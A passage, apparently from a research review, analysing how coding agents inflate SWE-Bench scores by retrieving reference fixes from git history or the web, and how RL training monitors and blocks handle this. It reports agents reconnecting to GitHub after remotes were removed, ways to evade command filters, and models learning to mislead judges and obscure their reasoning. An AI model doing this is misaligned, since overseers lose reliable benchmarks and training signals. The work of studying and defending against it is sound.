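The conflicting results on SWE-bench Multilingual seem easier to reconcile. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, where only the history changed, and between 1.6 and 5.1 points in Cursor's rerun. Its starting scores were almost the same, 84.7% with OpenClaw and 84.8% at maximum effort in Cursor's study. The OpenClaw result has a large standard error, so the difference between the drops could well be chance.

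Superconductor's rerun also closed two leaks by pruning the history and blocking GitHub. Rajendhran reports that 49 of 339 attempts had retrieved the solution before the change. An audit of the rerun's work logs found no commits from after the starting point. Grok 4.5 at extra-high effort, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. GPT-5.4, which had no contaminated attempts before the change, tied for first place with Fable 5.

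These rankings rest on only ten pull requests, too few to put 38 configurations in a precise order. A fair rescoring repeats every attempt, because if only the contaminated ones are repeated, the affected agents have to pass again while the others keep any lucky passes from the first round. It is unclear whether Superconductor repeated every attempt or only the contaminated ones.

### Other reasons for a score to change

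Blocking the network can stop an agent from doing honest work. An agent that can't install a missing test tool may submit an untested repair, and if the repair fails, that failure counts towards the gap. *Avalon-M1* found that the network couldn't always be cut off completely, because setting up a task involves copying repositories and installing dependencies. Its developers instead wrote rules that allow or deny particular sites, paths and types of request. The rules become stricter after set-up, before the agent runs its first command. This lets set-up finish, but the agent may still be unable to install something it needs later.

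Cursor's list of permitted registries reduces this problem, though Jain calls it only a best-effort control. The list may also let some answers through, since a registry can hold a newer release of the project under repair. With a restricted network, the sealed score can therefore be too low because installs break or too high because answers still get through, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

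Some task descriptions also depend on the web. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* bans web retrieval, but acknowledges that issues may include links or images that the agent then can't open. A developer could have seen them. The paper accepts this loss because it treats leaked answers as the more serious risk.

The effect of losing permitted history on agents' pass rates is largely unknown. All 339 attempts in Rajendhran's audit ran git commands, most often `git log`, so agents evidently use git routinely, but this doesn't show how often old commits help them pass. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same tasks with a pruned history and again with a single commit, which none of these studies did.

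Opus 4.6 provides a rough check on Cursor's results. Its score fell by less than one point on both benchmarks after it lost access to the entire repository history and most of the network. If these restrictions had seriously hindered ordinary debugging, its score would probably have fallen further, so broken installs and missing history are unlikely to explain most of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point loss. The check isn't conclusive, because a newer model might make better use of old commits or install more tools, and the restrictions would then lower its score more.

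Some versions of the container image can also hide the effect entirely. *Arctic-SWE* notes that the current images for SWE-bench Verified no longer contain the future history. If a team used them to rescore a model, both rounds would be sealed, and the team would find no gap from the history. Evaluators should therefore check that the fix is present in the open repository and absent from the sealed one.

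The two rounds should also run on the same machines at about the same time. On Terminal-Bench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks with strict time limits, the AWS team found that factors such as the speed of the model server and the number of tasks sharing a machine could each move scores by 5 to 10 points. The effect may well be smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, which doesn't impose such limits, but a slow server in one round could still produce a gap as large as many in Cursor's results.

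For the same reason, subtracting a sealed score from someone else's published score is not rescoring. The published score for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro is 53.4%. With the AWS team's software, the model scored 57.45% with the history open and 50.58% with it sealed. Subtracting the sealed score from the published one gives a gap of 2.8 points, less than half the 6.9-point drop the team measured when it kept everything else the same.

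## How much look-ups inflated measured performance

A look-up inflates a score only if the agent would have failed without it. *Inflation* is therefore the share of runs that passed because of a look-up and would otherwise have failed. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and copied the fix in 50 of them. If it could have repaired 40 of those 50 bugs by itself, look-ups inflated its score by 10 points, and its unaided score would be 70%. As a formula,

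inflation = aided passes × share of aided passes that needed the look-up

An audit of the transcripts estimates how many passes were aided by look-ups. The inflation also depends on what share of those passes would have failed without the look-ups. Nobody can observe this in a single run, because the history is either open or sealed. Rerunning the whole benchmark with the history sealed gives an average for this share, provided that nothing but the look-ups changed.

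A count of flagged runs can't replace this calculation because it includes failed runs and searches that found nothing useful, and it doesn't account for what the agent could have solved without look-ups. A count of history commands is an even worse measure of the inflation.

Agents also use old history for honest repairs. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) tests RucTangle, a method that splits a large mixed change into smaller commits that an agent can inspect. In one task, a coding agent had broken a project called poethepoet. Using the smaller commits, the model Nemotron found the one that had deleted code and restored the code. In another attempt, it suspected a function call, but looked elsewhere after finding the same call in an earlier version. All three attempts with this history fixed all eight failing tests, while none of the three without history managed a full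 repair. A filter that flags history commands would flag these honest repairs too, and a rerun with the whole history deleted would lose them.

### Most copied answers were not needed

Jain reports that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's passes on SWE-Bench Pro used a retrieved fix. The model passed 87.1% of the tasks, so if both figures come from the same runs, passes that used a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the score. Sealing the history and restricting the network lowered the score by 14.1 points, to 73.0%. If nothing else changed, the model lost about a quarter of the passes that had used a retrieved fix and could have earned the rest without one.

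Counting every aided pass as a failure would have given the model a score of about 32%, less than half of what it scored when it had to work alone. The 32% is a lower limit on the unaided score, because the model passed that share of tasks without help in those runs, and the 87.1% is an upper limit. Without the rerun, Cursor's audit would have shown only that the unaided score lay between the two.

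The estimate of a quarter is rough. If Cursor ran each task once per condition, chance alone would allow anything from about 18% to 33%. Errors by the auditor could change the estimate more. If half of the flagged passes were false alarms, only about 27 points of the score would come from aided passes, and about half of those passes would have needed the look-up. The inflation would still be 14.1 points, because it is calculated from the rerun.

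The rerun also gives a minimum for the share of passes that needed help, and this minimum doesn't depend on the auditor. If nothing else changed, Opus 4.8 needed help with at least 16% of its passes, because it lost 14.1 of its 87.1 points. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 of 74.7 points, so its minimum is 28%.

Agents copied many answers that they could have worked out, probably because an agent doesn't know at the start whether it will succeed, and a search takes only a command or two. In the pytest example, the agent searched for the fix even though the issue already contained the replacement line.

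### The same arithmetic with a ban on look-ups

In a second test of this reasoning, Ludwig and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with network access, once with the standard prompt and once with an added instruction forbidding look-ups. The table shows their results beside Cursor's. All columns except the last are percentages of runs or percentage points.

| Model | Score with look-ups | Aided passes | Score if every aided pass counts as a failure | Score with look-ups blocked or banned | Loss | Loss as share of aided passes |
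|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor) | 87.1 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 80.6 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 7.2 | 20% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 63.9 | 23.8 | 75.3 | 12.4 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 72.1 | 17.5 | 76.9 | 12.7 | 18% |

The NVIDIA containers held no future commits, so these losses can't be used to estimate the size of the history effect. They do show that aided passes are a poor measure of inflation. Qwen had twice as many aided passes as DeepSeek but lost less than twice as many points. Counting every aided pass as a failure would also have reversed the order of the three models, putting DeepSeek first and Qwen last.

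Chance can't explain the losses, which are about 3.6 to 7.3 standard errors with 300 tasks and three runs of each. The losses may slightly understate the inflation, because the judges still found aided passes in 3% to 6% of runs under the ban, and the human check suggests that the judges missed others.

The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 94.0% to 80.7% for Qwen and from 92.0% to 79.3% for GLM, slightly more than the ordinary score fell. It would have fallen much less than the ordinary score if look-ups had only made the agents more consistent on tasks they could already solve. Look-ups therefore gave each model passes on about 40 tasks that it could not solve in three attempts without look-ups.

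### When the loss exceeds the count

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points in the AWS experiment, which removed only the future history. The model had displayed the reference fix and then passed in only 4.67% of cases. Even if every one of those passes had needed the fix, about a third of the loss, 2.2 points, would remain unexplained.

The paper also estimates leakage for four Qwen models, presumably using the same count. The table lists the models with a substantial count. "Instructed" means the prompt included an instruction to inspect the history.

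| Model | Displayed the fix and passed (%) | Loss after sealing (points) | Loss as share of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.67 | 6.87 | 147% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.32 | 3.66 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.33 | 3.32 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 18.11 | 14.36 | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next, instructed | 27.60 | 21.12 | 77% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, instructed | 23.14 | 17.13 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, instructed | 11.79 | 7.83 | 66% |
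| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, instructed | 4.02 | 3.69 | 92% |

All of these shares are more than twice as large as those in the Cursor and NVIDIA results. Part of the difference comes from how hard the tasks were for the models. Suppose an agent looks up answers equally often on easy and hard tasks, and every successful look-up leads to a pass. The share of aided passes that needed help would then equal the share of tasks the agent fails on its own. Opus 4.8 failed 27% of tasks in Cursor's sealed run, and the share calculated from the audit is 26%. The three NVIDIA models failed 23% to 27% under the ban, and their shares are 18% to 20%.

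The AWS models failed between 43% and 57% of tasks after sealing, so we would expect about half of their aided passes to have needed the fix. The observed shares are higher in every row. One likely reason is that the count is only a lower bound. The agents may also have looked at the history mainly when they were stuck, which would make more of their look-ups necessary. In the instructed rows, the added prompt may also have changed the scores.

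If an undercount were the whole explanation, about 14% of Opus 4.6's runs would have been aided passes, since 6.87 points is about half of that. This is close to Datacurve's finding, as reported by VentureBeat, that more than 12% of the Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed on SWE-Bench Pro involved cheating. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the AWS and Datacurve figures are less contradictory than they look, because a model can cheat in 12% to 14% of its runs and gain only about 7 points from it.

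### Partial hints and repeated measurements

An agent can benefit from future history without seeing the fix, for instance when a later commit reveals how the repaired code should behave. Such a hint can turn a failure into a pass, but an auditor who looks only for copied code will classify the pass as honest. A sealed rerun captures the effect because it removes both hints and full fixes.

An agent may display the fix after it has written a different repair, and then keep its own version. According to the AWS paper, the agent may not realize that it should replace its work with the fix. In the NVIDIA runs with the standard prompt and the network on, 19% of DeepSeek's runs with a successful look-up still failed the tests, compared with 10% of GLM's and 9% of Qwen's.

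Small gaps need more caution, because the same set-up can produce different scores on different days. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested whether added instructions improve the coding agent Claude Code. To check for noise, he measured one unchanged set-up twice on the same 30 tasks. The scores differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.3. Conditions may have drifted before the second measurement. In his main comparison, he alternated between the two set-ups so that a slowdown would affect both.

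Evaluators who rescore an agent could do the same by alternating open and sealed runs. Giampieri's check used far fewer runs than the AWS experiment, so it doesn't cast doubt on the 6.87-point loss measured there. But it is a good reason to ignore most gaps of one or two points unless the evaluators ran each task many times.

Agents in sealed containers often keep searching for an answer. Those searches use up steps, so an agent may run out before finishing a task that it would have solved by starting on the code at once. The gap between the unsealed and sealed scores would then overstate the inflation. Fixes that the model memorized in training have the opposite effect, because sealing can't remove them and passes that depend on them stay in the sealed score.

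### The history and the web

Cursor closed the history and most of the web together, so the 14.1-point difference combines the effects of both. The audit gives a rough upper limit on the history's share. It found local look-ups in 9% of runs, which would explain at most 9 of the 14.1 points, even if every one of those runs passed only because of the fix it found. If only a quarter needed the fix, as in the audit as a whole, they would explain about 2 points. These figures apply only when both sources are open, because an agent that couldn't reach the web might have searched the history more often.

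The NVIDIA results isolate the effect of web access, because the local history contained no answers to find. With the standard prompt, cutting off the network lowered DeepSeek's score by 9.4 points, GLM's by 12.6 and Qwen's by 12.7. With the ban, it lowered DeepSeek's and GLM's scores by only 0.3 points each, and Qwen's rose by 2.1, which is within chance. Agents that weren't looking for answers therefore gained almost nothing from network access, even though they could use it for honest work such as installing a library, so nearly all of the loss under the standard prompt seems to be inflation.

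With the network off, scores were the same or slightly higher under the ban, even though the judges had classified 15% to 26% of runs under the standard prompt as passes aided by memory. The agents may have been able to solve those tasks without recall, or the judges may have mistaken ordinary knowledge for recall, as the human check suggests they often did. The agents may also have kept recalling code without mentioning it, since a prompt can't remove memorized code from a model. The result can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that memory adds nothing to the scores.

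When only the history changed and the internet was off, the losses in the AWS runs ranged from zero for most models to 14.36 points for Qwen3-Coder Next. *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which also changed only the history, found a loss of 8.0 points for Opus 4.7. History look-ups can therefore inflate a score about as much as web look-ups did in the NVIDIA runs, but only for a model that habitually reads later commits.

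### Why the effect varies

Models differ in how often they look up answers and how often they would fail without them, so a stronger model could copy more answers than a weaker one and still have its score inflated less. Suppose an agent copies the fix in 60% of its runs and passes each time. If it could solve half of the tasks alone, look-ups would inflate its score by about 30 points. If it could solve 90% alone, they would add only about 6 points.

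Instructions also matter a great deal. Qwen3.6 27B had leakage of 2.60% with the ordinary AWS prompt and 23.14% when instructed to inspect the history. The NVIDIA ban reduced GLM's attempts from 84.7% of runs to 9.8%.

More effort gives an agent more opportunities to search as well as more time to reason. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, raising Opus 4.8's effort from low to the maximum added 11.7 points with look-ups available and 7.7 points in the sealed environment. About a third of the apparent benefit of extra effort thus disappeared when the model could no longer retrieve answers. The gain for Opus 4.7 shrank much less, from 8.9 to 7.8 points.

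Whether a look-up can succeed depends on the environment. On DeepSWE, the NVIDIA agents attempted look-ups in 56% to 89% of runs with the standard prompt and the network on, about as often as on SWE-bench Multilingual. But they had aided passes in only 3% to 8% of runs, and the ban lowered their scores by 0 to 5.6 points. GLM had the largest drop, although the judges found aided passes in only 3.2% of its runs. With 339 runs per condition, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is probably mostly chance.

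### Benchmarks without a merged fix

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by writing tasks that no developer has already solved. In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models to invent long sequences of new requirements for existing projects. They avoided mining GitHub history partly because a strong model with only a command line can find newer versions of a project online. Their 30 tasks include 594 smaller requests, which a simulated user reveals during a conversation. The public project may still contain useful code, but it doesn't contain a merged change that satisfies these requests.

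Claude Opus 5, the best model on SWE-Journey, passed 52.2% of the tests for new functions at the end of its sessions. The AWS team measured the same model at 79.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, with the repository's future history accessible. The lower score on new tasks is not evidence that look-ups inflated the score on old ones, because SWE-Journey counts individual tests while SWE-Bench Pro counts whole tasks. The SWE-Journey score also depended heavily on the type of simulated user. Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the same tests when the user behaved like an experienced software architect.

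Giampieri's study includes the reverse case, a high pass rate that is hard to interpret. He tried Cortex on structlog, an open-source Python logging library, with tasks drawn from the project's own history. In seven of eight sessions, the agent passed the project's tests and style checks on the first attempt, and he concluded that there was little for it to learn. If the agent solved those tasks unaided, look-ups could have added very little, because they can only help in runs that would otherwise fail. But we would also expect a high score from an agent that had found the fixes. The pass rate alone can't distinguish the two, and eight sessions would be too few to measure any difference look-ups made.

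Giampieri ran another experiment on a small project that he built for the study. He replaced the text of a short guide to the project's rules for one kind of task with filler, then gave the tasks to Claude Haiku 4.5. In 6 of 18 runs, the agent used git to print the original text. Two of those runs passed, while all 12 runs without the look-up failed. With no guide at all, the agent had passed only 2% of tasks of this kind, so both passes probably depended on the recovered text, unlike most of the aided passes in Cursor's audit. The agent was looking for instructions rather than a finished repair, and four of the runs that found them still failed.

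### What happened to comparisons between models

The sealed results show that look-ups raised some scores more than others, which can make a benchmark rank models incorrectly. The table compares some apparent improvements before and after sealing, in percentage points. The first two come from the AWS runs on SWE-Bench Pro and the third from Cursor's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Newer model compared with older | Lead with leaks open | Lead after sealing |
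|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.5 | 2.9 | −3.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Opus 4.8 Max over Opus 4.6 Max | 14.8 | 6.0 |

Opus 4.6 scored higher than its predecessor when it could read the fixes and lower when it couldn't. The lead changed by 6.0 points, or about 3.6 standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. Without access to the fixes, Sonnet 4.6 lost its entire lead over Sonnet 4.5. In Cursor's runs, the newer model stayed ahead but lost about 60% of its lead. Some of that drop could be chance, since Jain doesn't say how many times Cursor ran each task. These results are the best support for Jain's claim that reward hacking is swamping gains in model intelligence, and they matter more than the average inflation to someone choosing between models.

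The rankings changed too. Among the thirteen models in the main AWS comparison, Opus 4.6 fell from third place to eighth, and GPT-5.3 Codex narrowly overtook GPT-5.4 for first. Qwen3-Coder Next, which the paper lists separately, scored higher than Opus 4.6 with the history open but lower than all thirteen models after it was sealed. In Cursor's table of eighteen configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last, while Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth. Opus 4.8 Max stayed first, and the gap between the top and bottom scores shrank from 15.9 points to 10.4.

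Artificial Analysis had good reason to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index once it became clear that some models were copying fixes, because the index exists to compare models and the leak helped some far more than others. Its objection applies to the unsealed containers, not to the tasks, although sealing the containers would not fix the badly specified tasks that OpenAI found.

The AWS paper has no sealed scores for several of the models that scored highest on the benchmark. Its results for Opus 5 (79.5%), Fable 5 (79.1%) and Opus 4.8 (68.5%) come from the public containers, which still include the future history. The inflation in these scores could be close to zero, as it was for most of the models that the team rescored, or it could be several points. The drop Cursor measured for Opus 4.8 can't be used to estimate the inflation from history alone, because it also includes the effect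 of web look-ups. Opus 4.8 also scored higher in Cursor's sealed environment than in the AWS containers with the history open, which is the reverse of the expected order.

The AWS team recommends that anyone comparing models on SWE-Bench Pro use sealed scores or report how much the models were exposed to the leak. Sealed scores are better because the amount of exposure doesn't show how many passes depended on the leak. Ludwig and colleagues plan to release their full transcripts and the judges' votes, which would let other researchers check the counts of aided passes. If evaluators also published the result of every task in both rounds, readers could compare the sealed pass rate on tasks where the agent had looked up the answer with the rate on the others. That would show whether agents copy mostly on tasks they can't solve, which we can currently only infer from averages.

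## Using audits during reinforcement learning

When a coding agent looks up an answer in the repository history during a benchmark run, its score is inflated but the model doesn't change. During reinforcement learning, the copied answer also earns a reward, and if the auditor misses it, that reward helps teach the model to copy.

### Poolside's weekend jump

Poolside's evaluators noticed that a training run for their model Laguna M.1 had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger and more mature models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way, so Adams and colleagues suspected reward hacking. They soon found that the task images contained unpruned repository history, which the agent was searching for the reference fix.

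Pruning the images did not stop agents from looking for answers. Reviewers later found that an agent on a Django task had tried to clone the project from GitHub and search the new copy's history. On an Astropy task, an agent had tried to download a packaged release and read the relevant file. Both commands failed.

Adams and colleagues don't say whether the 20% is in percentage points, which would mean the run started at about 44%, or a relative gain, which would mean it started at about 53%. They also don't give the model's score after the pruning, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from look-ups and how much from real improvement.

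The most important gap is that Adams and colleagues don't say whether the repositories used in training had the same leak as the SWE-Bench Pro images used to test the model. If they did, training directly rewarded looking up the history. If they didn't, the model may have become better at using a terminal and then exploited the open history during testing. The lack of a jump on other benchmarks doesn't show which happened, because benchmarks with clean images would show no jump in either case.

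Other developers did find the leak in training. *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a 2026 report on training agents, has a section on preventing reward hacking that lists git history first among the ways agents obtained the source code during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved fixes from git history in both training runs and evaluations. Xiaomi's developers trained Qwen3-32B in uncleaned images and tracked phrases such as `git log --all` in its rollouts. Their *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a tendency to earn rewards by reading future commits, although a count of phrases can only measure attempts.

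### Eight rollouts on one task

Many of these teams use a method called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each rollout with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the choices in a rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

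Suppose a group has eight rollouts. Two agents look up the fix and pass, for a reward of 1 each. The other six work honestly and fail, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each look-up has an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt has −0.58. The update makes copying more likely and all six honest attempts less likely, even if some of them came close to a repair.

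Training reinforces copying most strongly on tasks that the model can rarely solve by itself, and less on easier tasks. If four of the six honest attempts had also passed, the mean reward would be 0.75, and every passing rollout would have an advantage of +0.58, whether or not the agent had copied.

An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, fits this reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming puzzles that it could "pass" by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in every run on their hardest set of puzzles but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, where it also started about 70 training steps later. Overwriting tests is a different way to cheat from copying answers out of the repository history, but both earn a full reward for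 work that the agent didn't do.

Once all eight agents copy the fix and pass, every advantage is zero. The update no longer reinforces copying, but it can't discourage it either, and the model no longer learns anything about repairing bugs from the task.

### Sealing the training environment

The most direct response is to seal the repository before training. In the example, both searches would return nothing. If those two agents also failed to repair the bug, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. Sealing the repository would therefore waste some computing time, but it would avoid rewarding copying without relying on a monitor that could miss a look-up or flag an honest agent.

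The more history developers remove when sealing a repository, the less the model can learn about using it. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, the developers disabled git commands and hid the `.git` directory, so the model could not practise using old commits. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers kept the history up to the base commit and removed only later commits and the names that led to them, so the model can still learn to use the permitted history.

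Finding every leak is harder than removing one, so Xiaomi's developers gave a separate "hack agent" examples of known exploits and had it look for others in each training environment. It found many routes that their clean-up had missed. They closed these and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit. As the model being trained improves, it may still discover leaks that the hack agent missed, so the developers also audited rollouts throughout training.

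Sealing the repository history does little to discourage agents from searching it for answers. If an agent searches the history, finds nothing, and then fixes the bug itself, GRPO rewards the whole rollout, including the search. Over many rollouts, these rewards should be roughly canceled out by the penalties for searches in failed rollouts, provided that agents that search pass no more often than agents that don't.

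*The Verification Horizon* reports that a model called Qwen-Turbo still engaged in what the Qwen team calls repository-history mining after the team had removed later commits from the training repositories. The model did this in 21.11% of rollouts, and 56.55% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all rollouts. In another 4.32%, it retrieved an explicit solution, such as the changes in a pull request, and 72.34% of those passed. Searching the history no longer seems to have given the model an advantage, but retrieving a ready-made solution still did.

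This comparison is only suggestive, because it pools different tasks. Agents may search the history mostly when a bug is hard, which would lower the pass rate of rollouts that search even if searching helped. GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so training could still reinforce searching.

The team counts ordinary commands such as `git log` as signs of history mining, so the 21.11% isn't a rate of attempted look-ups either. In a properly sealed repository, the search for a pull-request number in the team's dotnet/winforms example could show only permitted commits, and penalizing it during training would penalize ordinary debugging.

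### Blocking a command during the run

Agents that can't find the fix locally may try to download it. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's developers removed remotes, branches and tags before training, but later in the run some agents began using `git remote add` to reconnect the repository to GitHub, while others cloned the project or fetched its history with `curl`. The developers did not want to cut off the network, because agents also need it to install packages and read documentation.

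The developers instead blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The agent received a message saying that the action was prohibited. The developers then read some of the rollouts by hand and report that the rule effectively eliminated reward hacking.

A rule this simple has gaps. It would catch the attempt to clone Django that Poolside recorded, but not `pip download astropy==4.3`, which contains no link to a repository. An agent could also evade the rule by writing the link to a file in one command and reading it in the next. A local search such as `git log --all` needs no link, so the rule neither stops nor discourages it.

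A false alarm from this kind of block does fairly little harm. An agent trying to read a library's source code may lose a turn, but it sees why the command failed and can still repair the bug and earn the full reward. In the group of eight, if one of the two blocked agents then repaired the bug by itself and the other failed, the successful agent would have an advantage of +2.65. Training would then reinforce honest work, which would not happen if the developers had set both rewards to zero.

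The Chinese developer Zhipu AI uses a more elaborate block for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. A rule-based filter first flags suspicious actions, then a language model judges the intent behind them. If the model classifies a command as cheating, the system blocks it and returns a dummy response. The rollout continues, because aborting it could destabilise training.

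The second stage should reduce false alarms, but each remaining false alarm could do more damage. After a clear refusal, an agent can try something else, but it may mistake a dummy response for real output. The Decoder describes exploits that download from GitHub or search for hidden test files, but none that use local git history. Its report is therefore evidence about how developers block answer-seeking in general, but not about how often GLM-5.2 searched the history.

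### Zero reward, a penalty or no update

If an agent has obtained the fix, the trainer has to decide what to do with the finished rollout. The table shows three responses applied to the group of eight. The penalty subtracts 2 from the reward, so a flagged pass earns −1. "Dropped" means the trainer removes the flagged rollout and calculates the average from the others.

| Response | Both look-ups flagged: look-ups | Both flagged: honest failures | One missed: flagged look-up | One missed: missed look-up | One missed: honest failures |
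|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalty | −1.73 | +0.58 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| Dropped | no update | 0 | no update | +2.45 | −0.41 |

If flagged look-ups get zero reward and the monitor catches both, the group has no successes left and gives no training signal. If the monitor misses one, that look-up is the group's only success, and its advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.65. The combined advantage of the two look-ups still falls, from 3.46 to 2.27, because the flagged one now has a negative advantage. But the update strongly reinforces whatever distinguished the missed look-up from the caught one.

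Penalizing look-ups discourages copying more than giving them zero reward, but it also rewards evading the monitor more. When the monitor catches both look-ups, the penalty teaches the model to avoid them, but it also reinforces the six honest failures, which aren't good examples of repair. If the monitor misses one look-up, the two look-ups' advantages cancel, but the difference between them is 4.00, compared with 3.02 under zero reward.

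Dropping a flagged rollout withholds the reward but does not discourage the behaviour. A look-up that the monitor misses still has an advantage of +2.45, so dropping rollouts relies heavily on the monitor catching nearly all look-ups.

Suppose instead that both passing agents in the same example worked honestly and the monitor wrongly flags one. Without a monitor, the flagged agent's advantage would be +1.73. With zero reward it becomes −0.38, the same as for an agent that failed, and with the penalty it becomes −2.00. If the trainer drops the rollout, the model only loses a good example, so dropping is the safest choice when false alarms are common. If the monitor tends to flag agents that read old commits, zero reward or a penalty would gradually teach the model to avoid the history it is permitted to read.

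Xiaomi's developers trained *MiMo-V2.6* with a grading agent that compares all the rollouts in any group containing both passes and failures. The grading agent can inspect the repository and run tests. It sets a rollout's reward to zero only when the evidence confirms that the coding agent depended on an outside or leaked answer, and the trainer then recalculates the group's average reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training.

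That standard should keep false alarms rare, but it probably misses more look-ups, and training reinforces each missed one more strongly. The standard makes sense here mainly because the developers had already removed so many leaks. The 2% includes only hacks the grader confirmed, so the true share could be higher.

### How accurate the monitor has to be

We can estimate when copying still pays. Let *s* be the monitor's sensitivity, *f* the share of honest rollouts it wrongly flags, and *p* the chance that an honest attempt passes. Assume that a look-up always leads to a pass. With zero reward for flagged rollouts, a look-up earns 1 − *s* on average and an honest attempt earns *p*(1 − *f*). Copying pays better when

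1 − s > p(1 − f)

If the model can repair a bug half the time and the monitor flags 5% of honest rollouts, honest work earns more reward on average than copying when the monitor's sensitivity is above 52.5%. If the model can repair the bug only 10% of the time, the sensitivity must be above 90.5%, which few monitors achieve. The NVIDIA panel had an overall sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 89% for successful look-ups. If those figures held in training, copying would still earn more reward on any task that the model solved less than about a third of the time.

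Penalizing flagged rollouts lets a less sensitive monitor make look-ups less rewarding than honest attempts. If every flagged rollout receives −1 instead of the usual 1 for passing or 0 for failing, a look-up earns 1 − 2*s* on average and an honest attempt earns *p*(1 − *f*) − *f*, where *s* is the monitor's sensitivity, *p* is the model's honest solve rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. On the task that the model solves 10% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, the penalty lowers the required sensitivity from 90.5% to about 48%.

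These calculations assume that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues tested that case by randomly flipping some of the correct labels for their programming puzzles. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, they estimated that cheating earned 0.8 on average and attempting the problem earned about 1.25. Even when monitors with random errors were right only 70% of the time, they suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors' mistakes follow patterns that the model can learn.

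### Training against a monitor

Wong and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times. In the basic version, they penalized Qwen3-4B whenever a larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged that it had cheated. Most runs still ended in cheating. The judge had been accurate before training, but Qwen3-4B learned to write answers that misled it.

Many of the tricks were simple. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge in place. The share that printed labelled test cases, as if the program had run them, rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly worse at catching cheats with these features, but each correlation was very weak, so no single trick explains the failure.

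The model's answers also misled judges that were not used in its training. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the original judge and by 30% to 34% for three other language models. A developer who trains a model against one judge and checks the result with another may therefore be falsely reassured.

The small model in these experiments wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the evasion appeared in the answers. Wong and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a penalty based on a model's visible reasoning can fail to stop the cheating and instead lead the model to obscure its reasoning. In a history audit, if the monitor excuses agents that say they are investigating a regression, training could teach the model to give that explanation before every look-up.

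Agents can't persuade a filter based on ancestry in that way, but training can still push them towards routes the filter doesn't cover. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, agents similarly turned to GitHub after their developers had removed the local answers.

A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself. Wong and colleagues found that light or infrequent penalties failed to stop cheating. Heavier ones suppressed more of it, but at the heaviest setting, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers. They also tried dropping flagged rollouts. Dropping those flagged by *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, stopped the model from changing that activity to avoid detection, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping those flagged by language-model judges had no benefit.

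They advise using a more capable judge and a low threshold, accepting more false alarms so that fewer cheats escape. This is nearly the opposite of Xiaomi's approach. A low threshold suits tricks such as overwriting the tests, which an honest agent has little reason to attempt. It is riskier for git history, because honest agents often read old commits. Developers could reduce that risk by first filtering out commands that reached only permitted commits, then applying the low threshold to the rest.

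These results come from one small model on short puzzles, so we can't infer from them how often a large coding agent would learn to hide a look-up. The Qwen team's training run in *The Verification Horizon* is closer to that case. Its monitor checked commands, network requests and edits against a list of risky patterns, such as opening the original pull request or querying commit identifiers. A match led to a penalty on particular tokens. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent read new rollouts and the team added any recurring shortcuts to the list.

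The team compared models trained with and without this monitor. The table gives the clean pass rate, which counts only passes that didn't trigger the monitor, and the total pass rate, which also includes flagged passes. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
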